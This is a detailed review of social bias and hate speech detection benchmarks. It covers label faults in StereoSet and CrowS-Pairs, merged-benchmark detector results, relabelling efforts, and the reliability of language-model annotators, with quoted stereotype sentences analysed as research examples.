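In *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues (2021) examined four tests of this kind. They drew up a list of faults and checked all 120 Winogender items, about 100 random items from CrowS-Pairs, and about 100 from each of the two parts of StereoSet and WinoBias. Of the items they checked, the share without faults was 6% for StereoSet's single-sentence items, 0% for its two-sentence items, 3% for CrowS-Pairs, 22% and 38% for the two parts of WinoBias, and 58% for Winogender.

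The standard is strict, since even a typo counts as a fault. But ignoring spelling, grammar and consistency errors raises the shares without faults only to 10% and 9% for the two parts of StereoSet and 7% for CrowS-Pairs.

An editor then counted each fault in the same samples. These are some of the most common faults. Blodgett and colleagues think the true counts are probably higher.

| Fault, per 100 items | StereoSet, one sentence | StereoSet, two sentences | CrowS-Pairs |
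|---|---|---|---|
| Text is unnatural | 35 | 34 | 30 |
| Topics do not match | 32 | 49 | 10 |
| Groups or attributes are not comparable | 39 | 5 | 8 |
| Neither sentence is the more stereotypical | 6 | 1 | 33 |
| Stereotype is absent, harmless or irrelevant | 17 | 11 | 12 |
| Neither group has power over the other | 16 | 20 | 8 |

The paper's title comes from a StereoSet item meant to test for racial stereotypes. The context is "I really like Norweigan [sic] salmon". In the "stereotype" continuation, an exchange student becomes the star of the art shows and drama performances, and in the "anti-stereotype" continuation, the student becomes the star of the football team. The context is about a fish, Norwegian is not a race, and neither continuation relates to salmon or Norwegians.

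Both datasets had passed a check by crowdworkers. Nadeem and colleagues kept an item if three of five validators agreed on its labels. Nangia and colleagues had workers check samples from both datasets, and the workers accepted 80% of the CrowS-Pairs items and 62% of the StereoSet items. But people can agree on which of two sentences is the stereotype without asking whether the comparison makes sense. On the CrowS-Pairs GitHub page, the dataset's creators now warn that the problems may make it a poor indicator of social bias in language models.

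### What survives the conversion

Some of these faults disappear when a test is turned into labelled text, because Majumdar and colleagues kept only one sentence from each pair. One CrowS-Pairs item contrasts a poor man named Vince who "had very little money" with a rich man who had very little money. The second sentence makes no sense, which spoils the comparison, but there is no comparison to spoil once the pair is split. Likewise, the clumsy phrase "little white Drew" doesn't matter if only the sentence about "little black Drew" remains.

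Any faults in the retained sentence remain in the merged benchmark. One CrowS-Pairs sentence is about a Scottish horse that somebody bet on, and another is about an eighth-grader who enjoyed a pirate ship. If these sentences are in the benchmark, they are labelled "biased", and a detector that correctly leaves them unflagged loses points.

The conversion also creates a new problem because it replaces a comparison between two texts with a separate label for each. Blodgett and colleagues discuss the pair "The mother was caring" and "The mother was mean". Comparing the two sentences can show which association a model gives a higher probability. Majumdar and colleagues' rule for StereoSet would instead label the "caring" sentence biased and the "mean" sentence unbiased. In a real StereoSet item, the stereotype is that "we need to save" Ethiopian children, and the anti-stereotype replaces "save"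 with "kill", so the rule would label the call to kill children unbiased.

Nadeem and colleagues argued that anti-stereotypes can also do harm, because any overgeneralised belief can hurt the group it describes. They therefore wanted models to assign equal probability to the stereotype and the anti-stereotype, instead of favouring the anti-stereotype. They also tried to collect neutral sentences but gave up because validators often classified them as stereotypes or anti-stereotypes.

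StereoSet still adds flattering stereotypes, which the hate speech datasets probably lack. A sentiment classifier rated 59% of StereoSet's stereotypes as positive, including the claim that Asians are good at maths.

### Mapping groups to axes

The twelve datasets classify the same groups differently, so Majumdar and colleagues wrote rules that apply to all of them.

| Target in the original label | Axis in the benchmark |
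|---|---|
| Arab or Middle Eastern people | Race |
| Muslims and other explicitly religious groups | Religion |
| Jewish people | Race and religion |
| National groups, such as Chinese or Mexican people | Nationality |
| Wider groups, such as Asian or Hispanic people | Race |
| Transgender people | Gender identity |
| Pregnant people | Gender identity |

StereoSet classified Arabs under race, while RedditBias classified them under religion. Majumdar and colleagues chose race because prejudice against Arabs goes beyond hostility to Islam. They counted Jewish identity under both axes because it is ethnic as well as religious. Their rules for transgender and pregnant people follow European anti-discrimination law, which treats both as matters of sex or gender. They dropped any text with a label that fitted none of the nine axes, such as political belief.

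Such rules take little work to apply, give consistent labels and are easy to revise. Somebody who thinks that prejudice against Arabs should count under both race and religion can change every affected label at once. The rules also fix one fault that Blodgett and colleagues found in StereoSet, by moving its many country names from race to nationality.

But each rule is applied to the old label, without checking the text. A rule can move the salmon item from race to nationality, but it can't correct for the fact that the item contains no prejudice. A comment that attacks Arabs for being Muslim goes under race alone if the original label was "Arab". A text can also be labelled with a pair such as race and religion because of a rule, not because of anything unusual in the text. About 12% of the biased texts target several axes, and Majumdar and colleagues note that many of those combining race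 and religion are simply about Jewish people.

### Removing near-duplicates

Majumdar and colleagues used 53% of the texts for training and as a source of examples, and 47% for testing. A model could score well by memorising training texts, so they removed 3,657 test texts that closely resembled one. They used a small language model to convert every text to a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and removed a test text if the cosine similarity between its list and that of a training text was above 0.9. Cosine similarity is 1 for lists that point in the same direction.

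The filter probably did not remove all the repetition. Two of the trained models classified every remaining BEC-Pro sentence correctly, which suggests that they had learned the pattern used to build the sentences. The filter may also have removed useful test cases. Two WinoBias sentences that differ only in "he" and "she" are nearly identical but can have opposite labels, and the test is meant to check whether a detector can tell them apart.

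### Results

The researchers tested two approaches. In prompting, a general-purpose model received a written policy describing bias on each axis, followed by a text to classify. It also received zero, five or ten labelled examples, chosen for their similarity to the text. The models had 8 to 72 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. One of them, Llama Guard 3, is a guardrail model, trained to screen chatbot prompts and answers for harmful content.

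They fine-tuned smaller models (125 million to 1.5 billion parameters) on the benchmark's training texts. They trained each model twice, once normally and once with extra weight on rare axes and on the rarer class (biased or unbiased).

This table gives the results for prompting with ten examples and for fine-tuning with the extra weights. "Missed" is the share of biased texts that the model classified as unbiased, and "exact match" is the share of all texts for which it predicted exactly the right set of axes.

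| Model | F1 | False positive rate | Missed | Exact match | Time per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prompted** | | | | | |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 75.2% | 18.6% | 35.9% | 48.6% | 371 ms |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 87.5% | 74.6% | 2.1% | 50.1% | 378 ms |
| GLM-4 (9B) | 87.0% | 77.5% | 2.3% | 78.2% | 385 ms |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 88.8% | 55.7% | 4.6% | 64.8% | 591 ms |
| Qwen 2.5 (72B) | 87.4% | 55.2% | 7.5% | 60.0% | 630 ms |
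| **Fine-tuned** | | | | | |
| RoBERTa-base | 92.0% | 32.8% | 5.0% | 81.6% | 13 ms |
| RoBERTa-large | 93.0% | 32.5% | 3.3% | 83.9% | 36 ms |
| DeBERTa-v2-XL | 93.8% | 22.5% | 4.7% | 83.4% | 102 ms |
| DeBERTa-v3-large | 93.5% | 25.3% | 4.4% | 81.4% | 55 ms |
| GPT-2-large | 89.8% | 55.0% | 2.9% | 81.5% | 32 ms |
| GPT-2-XL | 91.2% | 42.6% | 3.8% | 82.6% | 82 ms |

The F1 scores make the detectors look better than they are because most of the test texts are biased. The printed error rates imply that about 74% are biased, and a detector that flagged every text would then have an F1 of 85%. Without examples, the prompted models scored between 69% and 84%. With ten examples, the best one scored less than four points above the detector that flags everything.

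False positive rates are more informative. Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters flagged more than half of the unbiased texts, and even DeBERTa-v2-XL flagged more than a fifth. If DeBERTa had the same error rates on a corpus in which 1% of texts are biased, only about 4% of the texts it flagged would be biased. Many of the benchmark's unbiased texts mention a group or contradict a stereotype, which makes them harder to classify than ordinary texts. The false positive rate on web pages may therefore be lower, but recall may be lower too.

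Similar examples helped the prompted models more than random ones did. GLM-4's exact match was 78% with ten similar examples and 48% with ten random ones. But similar examples did little to reduce false alarms. The examples seem mainly to have shown the models which axis each dataset's labels use.

The extra training weights also produced more false positives. They cut the share of biased texts that GPT-2-large missed from 11.0% to 2.9%, but nearly doubled its false positive rate from 29.5% to 55.0%. The trade-off was better for DeBERTa-v2-XL, which missed 4.7% instead of 7.5%, while its false positive rate rose only from 20.3% to 22.5%.

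Fine-tuned models are much faster. At the measured speeds, RoBERTa-base would take about five months to classify a billion texts one after another, and Llama 3.1 (70B) would take nearly 19 years. The fine-tuned models' advantage in accuracy is harder to interpret, as the F1 scores on individual datasets show.

| Dataset | Llama Guard 3 | Llama 3.1 (70B) | DeBERTa-v2-XL | GPT-2-XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
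| HateXplain | 90.1% | 91.5% | 91.2% | 91.3% |
| RedditBias | 67.0% | 79.9% | 85.2% | 79.7% |
| StereoSet | 35.9% | 75.8% | 77.2% | 74.5% |
| BBQ | 16.8% | 73.7% | 94.7% | 91.1% |
| WinoBias, needing world knowledge | 0.8% | 41.6% | 91.8% | 60.3% |
| CrowS-Pairs (biased texts only) | 50.4% | 95.2% | 97.4% | 98.6% |
| Social Bias Inference Corpus (biased texts only) | 80.0% | 98.1% | 99.7% | 99.5% |

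On HateXplain, where most people would recognise the bias, prompted and fine-tuned models did equally well. The gaps between them were largest on WinoBias and BBQ, where the labels depend on conventions that a reader could not guess. The written policy lists "The woman is cooking" as an example of bias and "The woman is physically strong" as safe, although a sentence about one woman cooking is not prejudiced. A fine-tuned model gains points on the benchmark by learning such conventions, but it may also learn to flag harmless sentences about female nurses.

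Llama Guard 3 recognised hate speech well but missed most stereotypes. Its F1 on CrowS-Pairs implies it found about a third of the biased sentences. Developers therefore can't assume that a model built to moderate chatbots will also detect bias in training text.

StereoSet was the hardest dataset for DeBERTa-v2-XL. Faulty labels are a likely reason, since there is no pattern for a detector to learn that connects salmon and exchange students to prejudice. The datasets in the last two rows supply no unbiased texts, so the near-perfect scores there show that the detectors rarely missed a biased text, but not how often they would flag an unbiased one by mistake.

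All the test texts come from the same twelve datasets as the training texts. A stricter experiment would have left one dataset out of training and tested the detector on it. The prompted models date from 2024 and answered without reasoning step by step, so the comparison does not show how much better current models would do.

### Gaps between axes and texts with several targets

Majumdar and colleagues calculated the share of biased texts that each model missed on each axis, then subtracted the model's lowest share from its highest. They also compared texts that target two axes with texts that target only one of the two. For example, one ImplicitHate post targets both race and gender by describing relationships between Black men and White women as a war of conquest. All figures are differences in percentage points.

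| Model | Worst axis against best | Gender and sexual orientation together | Gender and race together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 75.6 | 79.5 | 71.8 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 30.0 | 27.7 | 14.4 |
| GLM-4 (9B) | 34.9 | 49.5 | 31.8 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 27.4 | 16.4 | 8.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 (72B) | 19.9 | 28.8 | 9.7 |
| RoBERTa-base | 18.5 | 32.4 | 25.1 |
| RoBERTa-large | 19.2 | 43.6 | 37.3 |
| DeBERTa-v2-XL | 20.8 | 27.8 | 30.5 |
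| DeBERTa-v3-large | 25.8 | 38.8 | 28.9 |
| GPT-2-large | 27.1 | 47.7 | 26.1 |
| GPT-2-XL | 30.0 | 38.8 | 29.9 |

The detectors performed worst on nationality and physical appearance. Physical appearance is the rarest axis in the benchmark. The mapping rules may partly explain the weak results on nationality, because a model has to learn that prejudice against Chinese people counts under nationality and prejudice against Asian people under race.

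The extra training weights narrowed the gaps between axes considerably, from 49 points to 18.5 for RoBERTa-base. An auditor who compared groups with the unweighted version could mistake differences in the detector for differences in the corpus.

The overall ranking reverses on texts with two targets. Llama 3.1 (70B) has smaller gaps than any fine-tuned model, although each gap has a margin of error of about 7 points. Part of its advantage may come from naming too many axes, since a model that readily adds an extra axis will do better when a text has a second target. Llama gets an average of 0.4 of the nine axes wrong per text, twice as many as DeBERTa-v2-XL.

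### StereoBias: reading the sentences again

Tomar, Murthy and Bhattacharyya (2025), in *Stereotype Detection as a Catalyst for Enhanced Bias Detection*, started from the same two tests but did not trust their labels, citing Blodgett and colleagues. They took the more stereotypical sentences from CrowS-Pairs, along with the stereotypes from StereoSet and some StereoSet sentences they call neutral (probably the meaningless options, since StereoSet has no neutral ones). Three annotators read all 5,012 sentences and judged separately whether each was biased and whether it contained a stereotype. A majority vote decided each label in the resulting dataset, StereoBias.

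The annotators had written guidelines and met regularly, but they still agreed less on bias than on stereotypes. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among more than two annotators, was 0.62 for bias and 0.77 for stereotypes.

The new labels separate cases that the rule for the twelve-dataset benchmark combines:

| Sentence | Biased | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|
| They always show up for free things "because they are poor people" | Yes | Yes |
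| "Women don't know how to drive." | No | Yes |
| A woman "was a fat slob" | Yes | No |
| Jerome told everyone to stick their hands up | No | No |

Under Majumdar and colleagues' rules, all four would count as biased if they came from the stereotypical side of an item. The annotators could also reject sentences that didn't belong in a bias dataset, which no rule based on the old labels can do.

But their judgements are open to dispute. Many people would call the sentence about women drivers biased, and it is social bias under any definition that includes stereotypes. Tomar and colleagues define bias as unfair discrimination for or against somebody, which may explain the "no". An American reader might see a stereotype about Black men and crime in the sentence about Jerome. It probably comes from CrowS-Pairs, whose writers often used a first name to suggest a race. All three annotators were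 Indian, and Tomar and colleagues acknowledge that the annotators' shared background may have influenced the labels.

Having two labels per sentence also helped in training. RoBERTa-large reached a macro-F1 of 0.741 for bias when trained on that task alone, and 0.774 when also trained to detect stereotypes. To test whether any second task would help as much, the researchers trained the model on bias labels from ToxicBias, the relabelled set of news-site comments, together with sentiment labels for film reviews. This raised the score from 0.622 to 0.636, while stereotype labels raised it to 0.653.

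Relabelling takes a lot of work, though. StereoBias required about 30,000 judgements for 5,012 sentences. For three people to read the whole twelve-dataset benchmark would take about 140,000 readings, or some 2,300 hours at a minute each, and much of that time would be spent on hate speech. Majumdar and colleagues cite psychological harm to annotators as one reason to automate the work. StereoBias also has less detail about targets, with five named categories and an "other" instead of nine axes.

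It would take less work to keep the conversion rules and have people read a sample. A hundred texts from each of the twelve datasets would show, to within about 10 percentage points, how often readers agree with the converted labels. That would be enough to decide which datasets to keep, relabel or drop.

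## Labels written by language models: BEADs and the antisemitism benchmark

A language model can label a large collection of texts far more cheaply than human readers can. Two teams tried this with social bias and reached opposite conclusions. Raza, Rahman and Zhang (2024), in *BEADs*, had GPT-4 label 50,000 texts for several kinds of bias and had experts review the labels. They describe the result as a gold standard. Felkner, Thompson and May (2024), in *GPT is Not an Annotator*, had GPT-3.5-Turbo extract stereotypes from a survey of Jewish people, and they concluded that researchers should leave such work to humans. Both models are now long out of date, but anyone who labels bias with a newer model still has to decide how to check the labels.

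### BEADs: GPT-4's labels, reviewed by experts

Raza and colleagues collected texts from existing datasets and Google News, and discarded any labels that came with them.

| Source | Texts | Main subject, according to the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw's 2017 Toxic Comments | 12,000 | Hate speech |
| Civil Comments | 10,000 | Hate speech |
| Social Bias Inference Corpus | 8,000 | Various social biases |
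| A dataset on ageism | 8,000 | Body image and ability |
| Google News, January to May 2024 | 5,000 | Occupations, technology, environment |
| Hyperpartisan news articles | 4,000 | Politics |
| Two datasets on news bias | 3,000 | Politics |

GPT-4 labelled toxicity as well as bias, so comparing its labels with the existing human ratings of the Civil Comments texts would have been a test requiring little extra work. The paper reports no such comparison.

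Each prompt to GPT-4 contained two or three worked examples. The model labelled each text as biased or not, toxic or not, and positive, negative or neutral in sentiment. It also marked biased phrases (such as "overreacting" and "bossy managers" in a sentence about women), named the kind of bias and the groups mentioned, and rewrote biased texts in neutral language.

The paper defines bias as language that is discriminatory, offensive, hateful or harmful towards social groups. But its list of kinds of bias is much wider and includes partisan slant, confirmation bias, climate change and taste in music, so someone looking for social bias would first have to select the relevant kinds.

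Twelve linguists, social scientists and data scientists reviewed the labels in three stages. They compared each label with the guidelines, settled ambiguous cases by consensus and relabelled texts where they thought GPT-4 was wrong. They also held calibration sessions and passed some disagreements to senior annotators.

This procedure is more thorough than any automatic rule, but the revised paper reports no results from it, such as an agreement figure or the number of labels the experts changed. It also does not report how many experts read each text. If only one did, each expert had about 4,200 texts to check, with several labels per text. At two minutes a text, that would take each expert about 140 hours.

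The experts also started from GPT-4's answer, and a reviewer who sees a plausible label may accept it even if they would have chosen a different one unprompted. *Unifying Models of Intergroup Hostility in Online Discourse* (2026) used GPT-5 to select social media posts that probably did or did not contain each of six kinds of hostility, but avoided this problem by hiding GPT-5's labels from the two people who then judged the posts. Their average Cohen's kappa was 0.64, a measure of independent agreement that a review of visible labels cannot provide.

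Raza and colleagues trained several models on 80% of the data and tested them on the rest. They also prompted two models with a few examples instead of training them.

| Model | Accuracy | Share of biased texts found | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, trained | 85% | 79% | 9% |
| BERT-large, trained | 85% | 81% | 12% |
| RoBERTa-large, trained | 84% | 83% | 16% |
| Mistral 7B, trained | 79% | 77% | 20% |
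| Llama 2 7B, trained | 77% | 72% | 18% |
| Llama 2 7B, prompted | 61% | 45% | 24% |
| Mistral 7B, prompted | 53% | 38% | 34% |

These figures imply that about half of the test texts are biased. If only 1% were, DistilBERT's precision would be about 8%.

Any GPT-4 mistakes that the experts left in place also count as correct labels in the scores. The most useful figure would have been GPT-4's accuracy before the corrections, which could have been calculated from the experts' changes.

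One result in the paper suggests that the labels need checking. To evaluate the neutral rewrites, BEADs used a later model, GPT-4o, to score the original texts for bias. BEADs treats these originals as biased, but by the paper's definition of the score, GPT-4o found bias in only 32% of them, and in 17% of the reference rewrites. Two models from the same company seem to have disagreed about most of the originals, and the paper does not explain why. GPT-4o may have applied a narrower definition of bias, or the scoring software may work differently from the paper's description.

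### Turning a survey into a benchmark

Felkner and colleagues wanted a test for antisemitism in language models that was based on what Jewish people report. They surveyed 203 Jewish adults, most of them white and living in the United States, about stereotypes they had encountered. The survey ran for about ten weeks in late 2023, and some questions let people describe stereotypes in their own words.

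Human annotators read these answers and extracted predicates, short phrases that complete a sentence such as "All Jews …". A program put the predicates into templates and paired each sentence with one about another group, for example "All Jews are greedy" with "All Christians are greedy". The benchmark, WinoSemitism, has 58,816 pairs. On average, the 20 language models tested gave the antisemitic sentence a higher probability in 69% of pairs, compared with 50% for an unbiased model.

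Extraction takes most of the human effort. It is also distressing, because the annotators should ideally belong to the community, and they spend hours reading about hatred and violence towards people like themselves. The researchers therefore had good reason to test whether a model could do the extraction instead.

The researchers gave GPT-3.5-Turbo one survey answer at a time and asked it for one stereotype, then kept asking for another not yet on the list until it had produced as many as the human annotators had found. Nobody would know that number in a real project, so the test was easier than real use. They ran it on the Jewish survey and on an earlier survey of LGBTQ people that Felkner and others had used to build the WinoQueer benchmark.

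Only 18% of the model's predicates for the Jewish survey and 5% of those for the LGBTQ survey exactly matched a human one. That alone proves little, since two people can word the same stereotype differently, so the researchers read all the model's predicates and sorted them into five categories. They published percentages, but the counts for the LGBTQ survey can be worked out because the percentages for its nine groups fit a total of 278 predicates.

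| Outcome | LGBTQ survey | Jewish survey |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 106 (38%) | Less than half |
| Right meaning, wrong grammar | 60 (22%) | About 20% |
| Opposite of what the person wrote | 17 (6%) | 3.4% |
| Invented, with no basis in the answer | 87 (31%) | Nearly 20% |
| Other errors, such as incomplete phrases | 8 (3%) | The rest |

(For predicates about gay people, the paper prints 20% as opposite and 2% as invented. The overall percentages come out right only if those two figures are the other way round.)

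The incomplete phrases were a particular problem in the Jewish survey. The model wrote only "control" for the stereotype that Jews control the US government, and only "believe" for the stereotype that Jews consider themselves superior.

The opposites were rarer but worse. Several lesbian respondents said they had been catcalled or treated as sexual objects, and the model turned this into "Lesbians catcall others" and "All lesbians objectify others". By the same calculation, 5 of the 17 predicates about lesbians were opposites. In a benchmark, these sentences would present lesbians as committing the harassment they had reported suffering. An automatic comparison of meaning can easily miss the mistake, because the wrong sentence shares most of its words with the right one.

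Many invented predicates repeated a few stock phrases, such as "are greedy" and "are manipulative" for Jewish people, and "are confused" and "are promiscuous" for LGBTQ people. These are real stereotypes and belong in a bias benchmark, but the researchers could have obtained them without a survey. They surveyed the community to record what its members had experienced, including things that outsiders would not think of, and a model that repeats the best-known stereotypes omits that information. Felkner and colleagues therefore concluded that using the model defeats the purpose of asking the community. Some of the "correct" predicates may also have been lucky guesses, because the same stock phrases appear among them.

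The researchers then built complete benchmarks from the model's predicates and compared the 20 language models' scores on these with their scores on the human versions. For the Jewish survey, scores on the GPT version accounted for 73% of the variation in scores on the human version (R² = 0.73). R² was only 0.14 for the LGBTQ survey and 0 for sentences about lesbians. Someone looking for the least biased model could therefore have chosen a different one depending on the version.

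Three features of the experiment weaken the case against the model a little. The paper does not report how closely two human annotators would have agreed, so the similarity scores have no human baseline. People also had to edit the human predicates for grammar, so it seems fair to count the model's 60 ungrammatical predicates as usable, which raises the usable share for the LGBTQ survey to 60%. The prompt required a stereotype every time and did not let the model answer that it could not find one. A better prompt might have prevented some inventions, though it probably would not have fixed the reversals.

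### Why the verdicts differ

GPT-4 was stronger than GPT-3.5-Turbo but still poor at recognising bias without help. *BiasAlert* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested both on human-labelled comments from RedditBias. GPT-4 judged 61% of them correctly and GPT-3.5 judged 50%. A detector that flagged every comment would have got about 57%, since another model in the test flagged almost nothing and got 43%. On CrowS-Pairs, GPT-4's accuracy was 43%, although many of that dataset's labels are doubtful. With step-by-step instructions, worked examples and similar posts from the Social Bias Inference Corpus, GPT-4 reached 69% on RedditBias. Using GPT-4 instead of GPT-3.5 in the survey study would probably have reduced the errors, but it is unlikely to have removed the need for human correction.

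The tasks also differ. The main question in BEADs has two possible answers, and a reader can't prove that "biased" is the wrong label for a news article just by comparing the label with the text. Extracting a stereotype from somebody's account is harder, because the model must work out who did what to whom. But the result is easier to check, because a reader can compare the extracted phrase with the original answer and see whether the model invented it.

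The biggest difference, though, is that Felkner and colleagues counted the model's errors before anyone corrected them, while Raza and colleagues published the labels after correction and did not count the errors. If Felkner's team had repaired the 112 faulty predicates in the LGBTQ survey and left out the error count, they too could have presented a benchmark verified by experts. If Raza's team had published the number of labels the experts changed, readers might have learned that GPT-4 was wrong 3% of the time, or 30%. The two verdicts are therefore compatible, since a model's raw output can be unacceptable while a carefully corrected version is good, but only the survey study gives readers enough information to judge.

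### When a model writes the texts as well

Some researchers have also had a language model write the texts, so that the label comes from the prompt. ToxiGen, which Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues published in 2022, contains about 274,000 statements about 13 minority groups. The researchers gave GPT-3 a list of human-written sentences about a group, either all hateful or all harmless, and had it continue the list. They labelled the statements that continued a hateful list "toxic" and the others "benign". For some statements, they also steered GPT-3 towards wording that a toxicity classifier would misjudge.

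This method produces a lot of prejudiced text without slurs or swearing, which is scarce in datasets that researchers collect by searching for offensive words. It also produces many harmless sentences about the same groups, so a classifier trained on the data is less likely to treat the name of a group as a sign of hate.

People who checked a small sample of the statements agreed that 94.5% of the toxic ones were hate speech, and they often could not tell GPT-3's sentences from human ones. These results support at least the toxic labels. But checking sentences one at a time cannot detect repetition across the dataset, and a model that writes hundreds of thousands of sentences from similar prompts may repeat itself a great deal.

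Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, measured how serious this problem can be. They worked with natural language inference, a task in which a system decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the original dataset, crowdworkers read a photo caption and wrote one new sentence of each kind. Proebsting and Poliak gave the same instructions to GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral, and obtained about 134,000 training pairs from each.

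They then trained a BERT classifier on the second sentence alone. Without the caption, nobody can know whether "Two women are swimming in a pool" contradicts it, so the classifier should have done little better than chance, about 33%. It predicted 72% of the labels correctly in the human-written dataset and between 86% and 96% in the three model-written ones.

It could do so because the models kept using the same words. GPT-4 very often wrote contradictions about somebody swimming. The word "swimming" appears about 16,000 times in the training sentences it wrote, and 92% of the sentences containing it are contradictions. If the word occurs once per sentence, about a third of all GPT-4's contradictions involve swimming. Mistral more often wrote about people sitting on a bench. A simpler classifier given only ten words got more than 60% of the labels right on each model-written dataset, but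 barely beat chance on the human-written one.

The labels were mostly correct. When Proebsting and Poliak read 300 pairs from each dataset, they agreed with 94% of GPT-4's labels, compared with 93% for the human dataset. (They agreed with only 77% of the labels from a fourth model, PaLM 2, and dropped it.) GPT-4's dataset would therefore have seemed at least as good as the human one in an ordinary check of label quality. The fault appears only when someone tries to predict the labels from information that should not be enough to determine them.

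The new sentences also contained gender stereotypes. The words most strongly associated with "woman" in GPT-4's sentences included "ballgown", "bikini" and "oven", while those for "men" included "suits", "football" and "gym". The human dataset had similar patterns, with "mascara" and "knits" for women. Some associations went against the stereotypes, such as "woman" with "scientist" in some of Llama's and Mistral's sentences, but using a model did not remove the crowdworkers' stereotypes.

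The experiment used one prompt and did not concern bias labels, so it does not show that ToxiGen has the same fault to the same degree. However, the stock phrases in the survey study suggest that models also repeat themselves when they write about prejudice. A detector trained on such text could learn to recognise the insults that one model repeats and then miss biased text written by people. An easy first test would be to train a classifier on incomplete versions of the texts, such as versions with the name of the group and the claim about it removed.

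### Newer models as annotators

Newer models recognise open hatred in English very well. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) tested four models in September 2026: DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash. They chose models suited to large annotation jobs, not necessarily the most capable ones available. They used HateCheck, a set of 3,728 short sentences written to cover different forms of hateful and harmless speech. All four models had a balanced accuracy between 95% and 97%, which is the average of the shares of hateful and harmless sentences judged correctly.

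Wang and Song then looked at 421 HateCheck templates, each filled in with seven groups in turn so that only the group's name changes. Hy4 missed 32 of the 325 hateful sentences about women (about 10%), compared with about 1.5% of the same sentences about the other groups. This gap was 8.3 percentage points for Hy4, 4.4 for DeepSeek and 1.6 for GLM. Hy4's miss rate was also 2.9 points higher for hate against immigrants than for hate against other groups.

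The models' explanations suggest a reason. Hy4 treated "I really can't stand women like you" as dislike of one person, but described similarly worded sentences about other groups as attacks on the group. This contrast appeared in 22 of the 30 templates where Hy4 had missed the sentence about women and caught at least one of the others. As Wang and Song acknowledge, a model's explanation may not show how it reached its answer, but the labels still differ between groups.

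Adding HateCheck's definition of hate speech to the prompt did not close the gap, although the definition lists sex as a protected characteristic. The addition also made one model worse at recognising hate against immigrants, whom the definition does not mention.

Taking a majority vote of several models would not solve the problem either, because all four models mislabelled the same sentence 9.5 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Many of these shared errors involve abuse of individuals, which the models label as hate speech and HateCheck does not, so some of the errors reflect a difference in definition.

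False alarms differed much less between groups when the sentences were the same. The apparent differences came mostly from reclaimed slurs (slurs that members of a group use about themselves), which HateCheck includes for only some groups. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) had found that commercial moderation services also flagged too many reclaimed terms, as well as too many replies that argue against hate, and missed implied hate.

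Real posts are harder to classify than HateCheck's sentences. *The Surge of Anti-Semitism in German Social Media* (2026) tested whether models could identify antisemitic posts in German, and reports an F1 of 83% for Gemma 4 (31 billion parameters) and 81% for Qwen 3 (32 billion). The prompts contained coding rules, definitions and examples of each category. These scores are good enough to help researchers find posts to read, but they leave many errors in a dataset that nobody checks. Some of the disagreements may be mistakes in the reference labels, which came from a single "expert", a master's student in antisemitism research.

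In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Antisemitic Incident Classification*, Halevy, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2026) asked two older models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, to classify reports of antisemitic incidents by type. Definitions helped most with rhetoric, such as old antisemitic myths, and examples helped most with acts, such as assault. This does not contradict Wang and Song's result, because a definition can teach a model a category it does not know well but may do little when the model knows the category and applies it unevenly.

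Labels for antisemitism also depend on which definition is used. Halevy and colleagues kept only incidents that count as antisemitic under both of two competing definitions, the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance (IHRA) definition and the Jerusalem Declaration. They left out incidents whose only labels concerned hostility to Israel, because the definitions differ there. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Antisemitism* (2025) includes the IHRA definition in some of its prompts. Labels from those prompts indicate whether a post meets that definition, so someone who prefers the Jerusalem Declaration will disagree with some of them, however accurate the model is.

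The evidence is weaker outside English and German. *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (2026) reports F1 scores between 0.40 and 0.47 on Bangla hate speech for several versions of Gemini 1.5 and 2.0. Larger models and different prompts made little difference. The tested models are now old, so the gap between languages may have narrowed.

The least certain area is stereotypes in polite language, which matters most for social bias. In *Do LLMs Align Human Values Regarding Social Biases?*, Liu and Chu (2025) gave 12 models scenarios that all expressed a stereotype. The models wrongly judged between 3% (DeepSeek-R1) and 33% (Llama 3.1 8B) of the scenarios to be unbiased, with GPT-4o at 12% and GPT-3.5 at 23%. They made more of these mistakes when the scenario involved no negative behaviour, for example when the question was who was giving somebody the chance to learn how to use a phone.

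But because every scenario was biased, a model that always answered "biased" would have scored perfectly. The 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 may have done something like this, since it missed only 0.1% of the scenarios from one dataset, while the 72-billion-parameter version missed 3%. Majumdar and colleagues did measure false alarms, and found them very common among the 2024 models they prompted. The newer tests cover hate speech, so they can't show whether current models do better on stereotypes.

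### From wrong labels to wrong conclusions

A small error rate can produce a false finding if the model makes more errors on one group than another. Suppose an auditor has 100,000 texts about women and 100,000 about Muslims, and 10% of each set is hateful. If a model misses hateful texts at Hy4's rates and raises no false alarms, it will flag about 9.0% of the first set and 9.85% of the second. This difference would be highly significant in a standard statistical test, and the auditor would report that the corpus is more hateful towards Muslims than towards women. Adding more texts would make the false result look more certain.

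In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often such mistakes happen. They took 37 labelling tasks from published social science studies, three of them on hate speech, and had 18 models produce 13 million labels. They tested 2,361 hypotheses of the form "texts in this group get this label more often than texts in that group", once with the human labels and once with each model's labels. They counted a conclusion as wrong if the model's labels showed a significant difference that the human labels did not, failed to show one that the human labels did, or reversed its direction.

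The best models tested, which included GPT-4o and others from 2024 and 2025, led to wrong conclusions about 31% of the time, and the smallest did so about half the time. These error rates give equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference. The study's scheme for drawing conclusions at random would have an error rate of 62.5%.

The 31% includes many results near the conventional threshold for significance, where a few changed labels can reverse the conclusion. The error rate for such hypotheses approached 70%. An auditor could avoid some of these reversals by reporting the size of a difference with its margin of error instead of declaring it significant or not. However, Baumann and colleagues left out texts on which the human annotators disagreed, and datasets labelled for bias usually contain many such texts.

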